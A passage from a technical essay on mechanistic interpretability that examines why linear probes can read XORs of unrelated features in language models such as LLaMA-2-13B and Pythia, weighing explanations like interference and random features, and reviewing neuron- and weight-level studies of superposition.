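Lee and Kondor tested two larger Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and found that the XOR required a quadratic probe at every layer they tested. This doesn't contradict Marks's results, because Lee and Kondor defined the degree of a probe in terms of the scores of linear probes for the input features. XOR is always quadratic in those scores, since no line can separate the cases where exactly one feature is present from the cases where both or neither are. We therefore can't tell from their result whether the full activations contain a separate XOR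 direction.

Their cross-token agreement task is more informative. Across Pythia sizes, a probe that could multiply two linear readouts had an AUC 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than a linear probe's. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) The gap suggests that these models don't make every relation between two features easy to read linearly.

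### Later probes for truth and negation

Most later evidence concerns the XOR of truth and negation. Marks and Tegmark had already found signs of it in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities pointed the opposite way for negated statements, so a probe along that axis detects whether the city is in the named country. In the last layers they examined, the two directions lined up, so the probe detects whether the statement is true. In between, the directions were roughly perpendicular, which means that both features were present with about equal strength.

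In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found the same two components in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The other also separates them, but its sign flips when they are negated, as the XOR's does.

The most detailed numbers are for Qwen2.5-1.5B and come from *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026). Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms, true and false, with and without a negation. A direction fitted to the affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A direction fitted to both kinds had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

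The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If the two directions are equally long, their difference (the XOR component) is about 1.6 times as long as their sum (the truth component). Consistent with this, Vicidomini found that when pairs of true and false statements included both affirmative and negated ones, the main direction of the true-false differences had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the XOR component and 0.157 with the truth component.

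This XOR is readable in several model families, and in one of them it is stronger than the truth feature. But these results don't test the claim about arbitrary features, because a model that handles negation has an obvious use for this XOR. As of late 2026, no published study seems to have repeated the tests with "Alice:" or "banana" on a newer or larger model.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained small transformers on Rule 150, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next value is the XOR of three neighbouring cells, so the task cannot be done without an XOR. After the first layer, a linear probe could partly read the neighbours' values but was at chance on the XOR. After the second layer, its accuracy on the XOR was 98.4%. The best linear rule on three balanced inputs gets 75%, as with two inputs, because it makes at least one error on each of two opposite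 faces of the cube of possible inputs. An XOR that a task requires can therefore appear abruptly in a single layer. Marks's post reports results for only one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, so we can't tell whether the useless XORs appear in the same way.

### What the scores establish

Marks's results show that in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, the effect of one feature on the activations depends on whether the other is present, and that this dependence is regular enough for one direction to capture it in new statements. They don't show which part of the model is responsible, because the activations had already passed through many attention, normalisation and MLP layers, all of which are nonlinear.

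The probe results also don't show that the model uses the XOR, because Marks did not change the XOR direction inside the model to see whether its output changed. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) found that, in a transformer trained on an arithmetic task, a linear readout could recover the intermediate quantities of a textbook solution with an R² of up to 1.00. A linear readout could also recover them to a substantial degree before the network had been trained.

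The claim can't be exactly true for every combination of features. If a XOR b is a linearly represented feature, then its XOR with a third feature c should be readable too, and so on. With n independent features there are 2ⁿ − 1 such combinations, counting the features themselves, and they are linearly independent functions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so exact linear readouts could exist for all the combinations of 12 features (4,095) but not of 13 (8,191). Marks tested only XORs of two features.

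Marks also probed far too few XORs to demonstrate computation in superposition, a handful compared with the 13,824 neurons in each MLP layer of LLaMA-2-13B. Exceeding the number of neurons in a single layer would take 167 features, with the XOR of every pair readable at once.

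## Why an XOR can be readable when the model has no use for it

Marks expected the probes to fail because a model seems to gain nothing by computing the XOR of "true" and "banana". Either the model computes such XORs anyway, or they need no computation of their own because nonlinear layers produce them as a side effect. The discussion of Marks's post and later theory offer four explanations, and more than one can be right:

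- **Usefulness.** Training rewards some XORs, such as that of truth and "not", so the model learns to compute them.
- **Computing in advance.** Early layers run before the context settles which combinations later layers will need, so the model computes many and uses few.
- **Interference.** The model computes a and b with some of the same neurons or attention heads, so its representation of each depends slightly on the other.
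- **Random features.** Any wide enough nonlinear layer makes XORs readable, trained or not.

| Explanation | Readable XORs | Untrained network | Effect of changing the XOR direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | those that help prediction | none | changes behaviour that depends on the XOR |
| Computing in advance | many, including useless ones | none | none until a task needs the XOR |
| Interference | pairs that share neurons or heads | weaker, if any | little or none |
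| Random features | any two strong features | about as many as in a trained one | little or none |

### How interference produces an XOR

Take any quantity h inside the network, such as one neuron's output, and hold everything except a and b fixed. Define its interaction as

Δ = h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0).

Δ is how much more h changes when a switches on with b present than with b absent. It is 0 for any weighted sum of a and b. Any h is a constant, plus a multiple of a, plus a multiple of b, plus Δ·(a AND b). So if a and b are readable, one quantity with a nonzero Δ makes a AND b readable too, and therefore the XOR, which equals a + b − 2·(a AND b).

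In a real network, a and b are spread over many activations, and the interaction has to change the direction in which the network represents a, not just its strength. One commenter on Marks's post suggested how attention could do this. Suppose two attention heads carry information about a, and each adds 1 to its own coordinate when a is on. The first head also carries information about b. Because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, the first head attends less to a when b is present and adds only 0.8.

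| Inputs on | Head 1 | Head 2 | Coordinate for b | Head 2 − Head 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The last column is 0.2 times a AND b. Adding the columns for head 2 and b, then subtracting ten times the last column, gives exactly a XOR b. If both heads had dropped to 0.8, the last column would be all zeros and no linear readout could compute the XOR.

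The readout needs a weight of 10 because the interaction is small, and that weight also multiplies any noise. XORs that arise from interference should therefore be readable but weak. The commenter expected them even in small models, with probe accuracy somewhat above 50%.

Marks gave the most weight to a related explanation. Computing "first name is Michael AND last name is Jordan" is useful to a model, and a probe could use the result to read the XOR. Computing the AND of "true" and "banana" has no similar use. But the model computes many other features, and some may be correlated with this AND beyond their correlation with either feature alone. A probe could combine these weak correlations to read the XOR. Marks found it a little surprising that two unrelated features would have enough such correlates to allow nearly perfect accuracy.

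In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas gives a third version of the explanation. In the dense AND circuit, the same neurons support every Boolean function of two inputs a and b, and only the readout differs, so XOR is readable wherever the network needs any logic involving a and b. The inputs may not even need to belong to the same problem. If a network solves two separate AND problems, it may reduce error by spreading both over all its neurons, and a probe could then combine an input from one problem with an input from the other. Newgas did not test this by training a network on two separate problems.

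### How a random layer produces an XOR

The random-features explanation requires no useful computation at all. A single ReLU neuron usually has an interaction, whose sign depends on its weights:

| Weights on a and b | Bias | h(0,0) | h(1,0) | h(0,1) | h(1,1) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The neuron in the last row has no interaction because its input never crosses zero into negative values, so the ReLU changes nothing.

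If the two weights have the same sign, Δ can't be negative, and if they have opposite signs, it can't be positive. This is because the slope of a ReLU never decreases as its input rises. When both weights are positive, for example, switching b on raises the neuron's input to where the slope is at least as steep, so switching a on then raises the output by at least as much as it would with b off. The rule holds for any bias and any other active inputs.

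A readout can therefore give a positive weight to neurons whose two input weights agree in sign and a negative weight to the rest. The weighted interactions then have the same sign and add up, while the neurons' responses to other inputs have random signs and largely cancel. As the number of neurons N grows, the average interaction stays about constant and the noise in the average falls as 1/√N.

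The size of the error is easy to work out if we weight each neuron by the product of its two input weights, which has the same sign as Δ. Let the input weights be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, let the biases be 0, and let s inputs be on. If a is off, its weight has no effect on the neuron's output, so the product averages to zero, and the same goes for b. If both are on, the average is 1/√(2πs). After rescaling so that a true AND gives 1 on average, the standard deviation of the error when neither is on is

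s·√(π/N).

With three inputs on and 1,000 neurons, the error is 0.17. It rises to 0.22 when one member of the pair is on and to 0.25 when both are. With 100,000 neurons, each error would be a tenth as large.

The same layer also keeps a and b readable. Weighting each neuron by twice its weight on a gives 1 on average when a is on and 0 when it is off. Combining the readouts of a and b with the AND readout gives the XOR, with roughly double the error of the AND, or about 0.35 when neither input is on. A threshold at 1/2 would be right about 92% of the time on those inputs, even though the layer was never trained.

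### The theorem and its conditions

Hänni and colleagues prove a stronger version of this result for a single layer of ReLU neurons with independent Gaussian input weights and zero biases. Each input has its own unit, and at most s inputs are on at once, where s stays fixed as the network grows. If the layer's width is of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, the AND of every pair of inputs can be read to within ε on every allowed combination of inputs, except with negligible probability over the choice of weights.

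The logarithmic factors come from requiring every readout to be accurate on every input vector. With 100 inputs, of which three are on, there are about 800 million combinations of a pair and an input vector. If the errors are roughly normal, the largest is more than six times the standard deviation. Keeping it below 1/4 with the readout above would take nearly 20,000 neurons, about four times the 4,950 needed to give each pair its own neuron. A probe needs far fewer neurons because it only has to classify one XOR correctly on most input vectors.

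The theorem is about AND, and the XOR result follows from the identity. The same researchers also tested XOR directly, and in a forum comment on an early version of the work they described training small networks of width 100 to output every pairwise AND or every pairwise XOR. When they replaced the first layer with frozen random weights and trained only the readout, the errors were about as small as before. They considered this weak evidence because they had not yet decided how small the error must be for a network to count as having learned the task.

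Hänni and colleagues suggest that the theorem could explain Marks's findings, but LLaMA-2-13B differs from the theorem's network. Its features don't have their own input units, its neurons are not plain ReLUs, and Marks's probes read the 5,120 activations that carry information between layers, not the 13,824 neurons. The error also grows with the number of active features. With 13,824 random ReLU neurons and the simple readout above, the typical error in an AND reaches 1/4 when only about 17 equally strong inputs are on.

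### Ten random layers

Another commenter tested whether random layers produce XORs when stacked, as in a transformer. The commenter passed random lists of +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialised ReLU layers with skip connections. Linear probes could read the XORs when the list consisted of many copies of a shorter list, but not when each position was an independent feature.

A counting argument shows that the failure was unavoidable. If the features are independent and each is on half the time, the XORs of different pairs are uncorrelated. Linear readouts from d activations can fully explain at most d uncorrelated functions, or partly explain a larger number. With 1,000 features in 1,000 dimensions there are 499,500 pairs, so the readouts can explain at most 0.2% of an XOR's variance on average. This limit applies to both trained and random weights. If the 1,000 positions instead hold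 25 copies of 40 features, there are only 780 pairs, so the limit doesn't rule out reading every XOR.

So the experiment isn't evidence against random features in particular. It shows that copying features helps because there are then fewer independent features for the same number of dimensions. The commenter thought transformers often represent features redundantly, though perhaps not enough to produce this effect.

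A narrow dataset has a similar effect, because few features vary in it. This may be why XORs were easier to read in statements about cities than in product reviews, although the two tests also used different models. Interference and random features would both make XORs easier to read in a narrow dataset.

The theorem's guarantee for very many pairs doesn't contradict the counting argument, because the theorem applies to sparse inputs and bounds the error on each one. When nearly every AND is almost always false, small errors on every input can still add up to more than the AND's variance.

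### Why XORs are weaker than the features they combine

The XOR of truth and "Alice:" was too weak to stop a truth probe trained on Alice statements from working on Bob statements. Shah explained this by calling the original features "basic" and their XORs "derived", and arguing that derived features should be less salient, meaning that activations vary less along their directions. Suppose feature a has strength 2 and its XOR with b has strength 1, and a probe for a, trained only where b is off, weights each direction by its strength. When b is off, switching a on also turns the XOR on, so the score rises by 2² + 1² = 5. When b is on, switching a on turns the XOR off, so the score rises by 2² − 1² = 3. The probe still classifies every input correctly, but with a smaller margin when b is on.

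Shah expected this difference under either of two broad explanations. If XORs are incidental, the effect should fade as they combine more features. If the model learns XORs because they are useful, it should devote less capacity to the less useful ones.

The random-layer calculation supports the first of these expectations. Multiplying the inputs for a and b by α and β, both less than 1, multiplies the readout for a by α but the interaction by αβ. If both features are a tenth as strong, their own signals fall to a tenth and the signal for their XOR falls to a hundredth. For a smooth nonlinearity, an interaction among three weak features is proportional to the product of all three strengths, so it is even weaker.

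Marks suggested that models might keep track of which features are basic and make them more salient. Shah thought no tracking was necessary, since basic features could have larger weights or derived features could be subject to more interference. Marks considered such a difference in weights a kind of tracking, and thought it might help researchers find a model's basic features.

They also disagreed about whether XORs create a new kind of problem for probes. Shah saw the problem as an ordinary spurious correlation, because a and a XOR b always have the same value in training data where b is off. Marks accepted this description but thought the consequences were unusual, because nobody can balance a dataset against every Boolean function of every unwanted feature.

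### The problem of XORs of XORs

Usefulness is an especially weak explanation for why a model would compute XORs of pairs of features but not of three or more. Shah argued that larger combinations would help prediction much less than pairs, so the model wouldn't learn them. Marks replied that the pairs in the experiments were already useless. A model that computes useless pairs must have learned something like "compute many XORs", and it is then unclear why it would stop at pairs. To stop there, it would need some way to distinguish an original feature from an XOR it had already computed.

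Readable functions take up dimensions even if the model doesn't use them. This rules out another explanation Marks considered, that incidental XORs might not use up any of the model's capacity. A reader of the post showed this with a theorem by Forster. If every combination of n features occurs, linear thresholds can classify all their multi-way XORs only if the network has at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. In LLaMA-2-13B, all the multi-way XORs can therefore be readable for at most 24 features, however the XORs arise.

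The model also has too few dimensions to represent the XOR of every pair when it has many features. If it had 1,000 independent features that were each on half the time, the same counting as in the experiment with random layers shows that its 5,120 dimensions could explain at most about 1% of the variance of an average pairwise XOR. The claim about arbitrary features can therefore hold only for a limited set of strong features, for sparse features with some error, or on data where few features vary. One reader predicted that XORs would appear only among the most salient features, which would keep their number manageable.

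### How the explanations fare

Usefulness is a good explanation for the XOR of truth and "not", which can be stronger than truth itself. Marks pointed out that an XOR this strong would be hard to explain as incidental. Shah agreed that usefulness must account for it and expected incidental effects to account for the other XORs. Shah also cautioned that it is hard to tell which features help predict the next token, but nobody has proposed a use for the XOR of truth and "banana".

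If models compute XORs in advance, that would also explain the useless ones. The commenter who proposed this compared early layers to a reservoir computer, which passes its input through a large fixed network and trains only the readout. If this is right, the useless XORs should disappear from models that predict almost perfectly, and from models trained to be sparse or to imitate a larger model with fewer resources. Removing the XORs should also make a model worse at learning new tasks from examples in its prompt. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions, and the explanation has the same difficulty with XORs of XORs.

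The main evidence against random features is the shuffled-weight control, in which a probe for an XOR failed on LLaMA-2-13B with its weights shuffled. But the calculation above suggests that the probe might fail even if random layers can produce XORs. In a shuffled network, attention no longer picks out relevant words, so "Alice:" at the start may leave only a weak signal at the final full stop. A probe may still detect that signal, but its interaction with "not" would be even weaker. The control therefore shows that training matters, but not whether it creates new XORs or just makes the original features strong enough to interact.

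Another commenter objected to using a random network as the control at all. Training may favour representations from which later layers can read many different functions linearly. A random network would lack such representations, so failing to read XORs from it wouldn't show that the trained model had computed each XOR for a purpose. This commenter predicted that XORs would be harder to read in layers before the one Marks probed.

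Interference best explains the weak XORs in LLaMA-2-13B, though the evidence is indirect. It accounts for why they were readable but not prominent, and why they depended on training. The results from small models support it less, though low probe scores don't rule out a faint interaction. Most plausibly, the model learns a few strong XORs because it needs them, and shared computation produces many weak ones as a by-product.

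If the weak XORs are interference, we shouldn't count them as additional functions that the model has learned to compute, though they may be evidence that features share neurons or heads.

### Readable and used

Hänni and colleagues infer more broadly from their theorem that a probe can detect a concept that no later computation uses. They add that even a direction that explains, say, 80% of a concept's variance may not be strong evidence that the model uses the concept. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of a six-level scale of claims about a feature.

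*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows in a simulation that random features can be as readable as trained ones, even for quantities that a network was trained to represent. The simulation passed two random numbers through 256 fixed cosine functions and then through a small ReLU network. Once the network's width reached about 100, a linear readout recovered the two numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network, about as well as from a trained one.

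The networks differed when the researchers instead predicted the activations from the two numbers. In a network of width 1,024 trained with strong weight decay, the numbers explained 99% of the variance in the activations. Without weight decay they explained 78%, and in a random network about 20%. The researchers hypothesise that reading a low-variance direction takes large readout weights, which weight decay penalises, so training moves the quantities the network needs into high-variance directions.

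If language models behave similarly, a useful XOR, such as that of truth and "not", should become strong, while an incidental one, such as that of "Alice:" and "not", should stay weak. But variance is only weak evidence of whether the model uses an XOR, because a later layer can still read a weak direction, and in superposition many features share the variance, so each has only a small part.

Interventions give more direct evidence. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets. At a closing bracket, linear probes could recover the nesting depth, the distance to the matching opening bracket, and the type of the most recent bracket still open. Removing the probe directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket made performance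 collapse. The comparison would be stronger if all three had been tested with the same kind of intervention, because blocking attention can remove more information than removing a probe direction does.

An intervention can also fail because the probe found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens in ordinary least-squares regression. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

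covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a component with very little variance can receive a huge weight because of a small accidental covariance.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. They replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to match. With the unpenalised probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as without intervention. With a suitable penalty it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained for the intervention. Yet the unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.25, measured on the same prompts used for fitting.

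A similar problem could affect any intervention on Marks's XORs. With fewer training examples than dimensions, many directions separate the training data, and which one a probe finds depends on how the probe is fitted. If changing that direction had no effect, the model might still use the XOR along another direction.

### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published an intervention along the XOR direction of two unrelated features in a language model. The closest results are the above studies of other features.

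Such an experiment could start with a statement that contains both "Alice:" and "not", for which the XOR is false. The experimenter would shift the activations along the XOR direction to the value typical of a true XOR, without changing the components for "Alice:" and "not". If the XOR is readable only because of interference or random features, this shift should have no more effect than an equally large shift in an unrelated direction with similar variance. The XOR of truth and "not" would be a positive control, since a method that can't change the model's behaviour through that XOR would not be informative about the useless ones. To avoid the problem that Emneby and colleagues found, the experimenter should try several penalties and choose between them by their effect on the positive control.

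Testing whether the model computes XORs before it needs them requires a task that makes the XOR useful. The prompt could contain several statements labelled according to the XOR of "Alice:" and "not", followed by one for the model to label. If the model computes the XOR in advance, removing the XOR direction should reduce its accuracy on this task but have little effect on ordinary text. If the model instead computes the XOR in a later layer, removing the earlier direction should make little difference.

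Comparing trained and random networks of equal width would be more informative if a and b were equally strong in both. Otherwise the XOR may be weaker in the random network only because a and b are weaker there. The experimenter would also need to fit a new probe for each network, using the same penalty and enough data to avoid the flawed split in Marks's first tests. If the XOR is as readable in the random network as in the trained one, training isn't needed to produce it.

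One commenter proposed testing whether XORs are readable because of interference or because they are useful, using a small network with a known set of features and a task that doesn't require combining them. Researchers could train it to output each feature separately, then probe for the XORs. If interference is the cause, the XORs should become easier to read as more features share the same neurons, at least until noise from the other features hides them. A network with hand-set weights would be a stricter test, because its designer could be certain that no part of it was there to compute an XOR.

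## Single neurons and weights in language models

A linear probe for an XOR combines thousands of activations, so its accuracy doesn't show which neurons computed the XOR. Other researchers have examined the neurons and weights of language models directly and found neurons that respond to many unrelated word sequences, as well as a lookup of athletes' sports that spans several layers. No one has yet used these methods to count more functions in a language model's layer than it has neurons.

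### Neurons that detect word sequences

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for the neurons that best predict a given feature. They used sparse probes, linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe picks out a single neuron, and raising k shows how much other neurons improve the prediction. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models use the GELU activation function, a smooth version of the ReLU.

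The features included 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something different together than apart. The probe for "social security" had to distinguish it from pairs that share only one of its words, such as "social media" or "national security". For each compound word, many individual neurons made this distinction almost perfectly.

On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired on many unrelated sequences. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would have mistaken it for a detector of that word fragment.

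Combining neurons removes most of the ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each neuron also responds to other sequences, some more strongly, but these differ from neuron to neuron. Summing the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other sequence in the data. The readout in the random-subset construction works the same way.

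The three neurons mostly stayed off when only one of the words was present, which requires a nonlinearity. This is better evidence of computation than high accuracy on this task, which isn't sufficient on its own because AND is linearly separable. In Pythia, the MLP in layer 0 receives only the current token, so the neurons in layer 1 are the first MLP neurons to receive both words. A neuron in layer 2 or 3 could be passing on an AND computed in an earlier layer.

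Word sequences are well suited to sharing neurons because only one two-word sequence can end at any position, so two of them never interfere by being active at once. Gurnee and colleagues also reasoned that neurons detecting sequences in superposition should have large input weights and large negative biases, and they found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. But a neuron that computes a single AND also needs a negative bias, so the pattern suggests that early layers detect combinations of inputs but does not show that those combinations share neurons.

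The paper's ablations tested a different kind of neuron, called context neurons, which respond to contexts such as French text or Go code. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and had little effect on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the increase was only 0.2%. These results show that the models use the context neurons. The evidence for the three "social security" neurons comes only from their activations, so we don't know whether later layers add them up as the probe does.

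### Other reasons for a neuron to respond to many things

A neuron may also respond to several features because the features are rotated relative to the neurons, as in the 45-degree example from Shi and colleagues. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons for each compound word with the 50 best directions in a random basis. The neurons predicted the compound words better, so the features are not in a completely arbitrary rotation. The test doesn't exclude rotations among a few neurons, because two features spread over the same two neurons would still be much easier to read from either neuron than from a random mixture of thousands.

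The neuron might also respond to a single broader property that nobody has identified. Neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports turned out to respond to most words about the sport, and the supposed hockey neuron looked more like a detector of Canadian things. It's hard to imagine a property shared by "prime factors" and "Schönhe", but this explanation is difficult to rule out for less extreme combinations.

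A combination of broad properties can also identify a narrower one. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". A probe would need all three neurons, as it did for "social security", but the layer would have computed only three functions.

Redundancy matters too, because the number of meanings per neuron is only half of the calculation. Suppose a layer has N neurons and computes F functions, each neuron serves r functions, and each function uses c neurons. Counting the connections from both sides gives Nr = Fc, so

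F/N = r/c.

If each neuron serves r functions and each function uses c neurons, the layer computes more functions than it has neurons only when r is greater than c. For "social security", c is at least 3. It may be much larger, since even the 50th-best neuron for a compound word was a good predictor, although the task was easy enough to exaggerate this. If c is 50, each neuron would have to serve more than 50 functions for the layer to compute more functions than it has neurons.

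Nobody has measured r and c for a whole layer. The 21 compound words are far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer of the one-billion-parameter model. Gurnee and colleagues argue for superposition from the number of things language models recognise, and think GPT-3 probably recognises more people than it has neurons (about five million). Their estimate of how much a model has to compute is plausible, but it doesn't show how the computation is distributed across neurons.

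Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active could fire at a time, and most of these neurons had a clear meaning. They then distilled one of these layers into an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons, which reproduced its output with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

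The researchers measured how active the dense neurons were when each sparse neuron fired. For each sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. Each dense neuron, in turn, drew 80% of its associations from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts after the word "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon".

The ratio of 150 to 20 is 7.5, close to the 8 that the two widths would give for any pattern of associations. The contrast is therefore weak evidence of superposition, though Korznikov and colleagues treat it as a signature. The more informative result is that each sparse neuron's activity is associated with so few of the 1,024 dense neurons, which didn't happen in a random baseline. Even so, an association between activations doesn't mean that the sparse neuron's value can be read from the dense layer.

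Sparse neurons that often fired together also tended to use the same dense neurons. Efficient sharing would produce the opposite, since features interfere most when they are active together. The pattern fits better with the dense layer merging related features into broader ones.

The dense layer could also have reached a low error by copying the most useful sparse neurons and dropping the rest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes a search for such copies in a narrow student network with 2,560 neurons. About 9% of the teacher's neurons had a close match in the student's weights. Another 7% had no match but passed a test for being represented in the student's activations. This test is a weak indicator of superposition, because the student's neurons predicted the activations of unmatched neurons with a median R² of 0.62 for those that passed and 0.53 for those that failed.

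### Looking up athletes' sports

A better test would trace functions that a language model must compute through its neurons. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Fact Finding* (December 2023), which studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

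The study first removed the parts of the model that weren't needed to recall an athlete's sport. For names of two tokens, attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6, then turn the sum of the two names into a linear representation of the sport. This step has to be nonlinear because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but someone called Michael Duncan might not. The reduced model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

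The simplest hypothesis was that the neurons act as shared ANDs. A neuron that covers Jordan and Duncan receives equal weights from all four of their names and has a negative bias, so it computes

(Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan).

The neuron also fires on "Tim Jordan", but each athlete has many such neurons, and each one fires on a different set of other athletes. Their outputs add up for the right facts, while the errors largely cancel. The additive solution to the eight-name toy task works the same way. If the hypothesis is true, each neuron works directly from the names, and the same neurons supply every fact about an athlete.

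The first of the team's three predictions was that the five layers work in parallel, with none depending on another's output. To test this, the team took each pair of layers and replaced the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input with its average. Performance dropped substantially, especially for connections from layer 2. This doesn't quite refute shared ANDs, because the later layers might rely only on a fixed change that layer 2 makes to every name, such as doubling the surname's signal.

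The second prediction was that a neuron matters equally for every fact about an athlete. The researchers found nine facts about Michael Jordan the model could recall, including his sport, his team, his shirt number and his role in *Space Jam*. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured how much this changed the probability of each fact. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the effects on his NBA draft year and on the year of one of his Olympic appearances.

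This is evidence against neurons that output everything about Jordan, though it comes from a single athlete. The method may also be too insensitive to detect neurons shared between facts, since even the effects on "plays basketball" and "plays in the NBA", two closely related facts, showed no clear correlation. Other neurons may compensate when one is missing, which would hide part of its role.

The third prediction was that the neurons that feed the sport to later layers compute the ANDs themselves. To check this, the team used the same interaction Δ that measures how an XOR becomes readable, and compared its value before and after each neuron's nonlinearity. With a ReLU for simplicity, the two cases look like this:

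| Neuron | Neither name | Only Michael | Only Jordan | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the AND: before | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Computes the AND: after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes on an earlier AND: before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes on an earlier AND: after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first neuron increases the interaction. The team added up such increases across neurons, weighting each by the neuron's direct effect on an attention head that extracts the sport. For the median athlete, they accounted for about 23% of the total interaction reaching that head. Most of the nonlinear computation therefore passes through an intermediate step. The team acknowledges making many subjective choices in this calculation, but other reasonable choices gave similar results.

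These tests reject the version in which every neuron works directly from the names and serves all facts equally. Neurons could still share ANDs in one layer and pass the results to the next.

The team's second hypothesis was that early layers "hash" each name, giving it a representation unrelated to those of other names that share a word with it, and that later layers look up the sport. The evidence also contradicts the pure form of this hypothesis. If early layers only hashed, a linear probe for the sport would stay near its starting accuracy until the lookup began. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly from about 50% on the raw names (chance is 33%), with a larger jump at layer 5. The MLP outputs were also larger for known athletes than for unknown combinations of names, so the early layers already process the two differently.

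The evidence is still consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which early layers partly hash the names and partly look them up. If a layer were linear, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same average as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between these averages on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than arbitrary unknown ones. The distance was 0.6 to 0.7 for most layers, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 when the team shuffled the MLP weights.

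Interactions between unrelated features are stronger in the trained layers than in the shuffled ones, which gives some support to the idea that readable XORs depend on training. Swapping the names of unknown people gave about the same score, so the interactions aren't specific to memorised athletes.

At least one neuron, in layer 5, had a recognisable role. It distinguished baseball players from other athletes with an AUC of 0.89, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.17 to 0.28. It also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping", which the team described as seemingly unrelated. But the neuron also lowered the probability of American football, and a reader of the post pointed out that goalkeeping indicates that "football" means soccer. So the response to "goal", at least, may reflect a property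 broader than baseball.

The team considered its attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup mostly a failure. Even a complete explanation would not have shown that the layers compute more functions than they have neurons, because the five layers have about 50,000 neurons and the task involves only 1,500 athletes. The model can probably recall far more than 50,000 facts, but the study doesn't show how many of them use these neurons.

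### Splitting the weights into parts

A different approach starts from the weights and needs no list of features. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weight matrices of a small language model into rank-one matrices. Each rank-one matrix responds to one direction in its input and writes along one direction in its output. Together, the parts of a weight matrix add up to the original, apart from a small remainder. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with 3,072 MLP neurons.

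For every position in a text, a second network predicts which parts of the model are needed. Training reduces the number of parts this network marks as needed, while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when the other parts are partly or wholly removed, in any combination. Some combinations are random, and an adversary chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

The method can produce more parts than a matrix has rows or columns. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes an earlier version, gives the detection of computation in superposition as the reason for allowing this. In the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 parts, but training left only 9,972 in use:

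| Layer | Parts in use, all six matrices | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 3,072 |
| 1 | 848 | 3,072 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 3,072 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 3,072 |
| Total | 9,972 | 12,288 |

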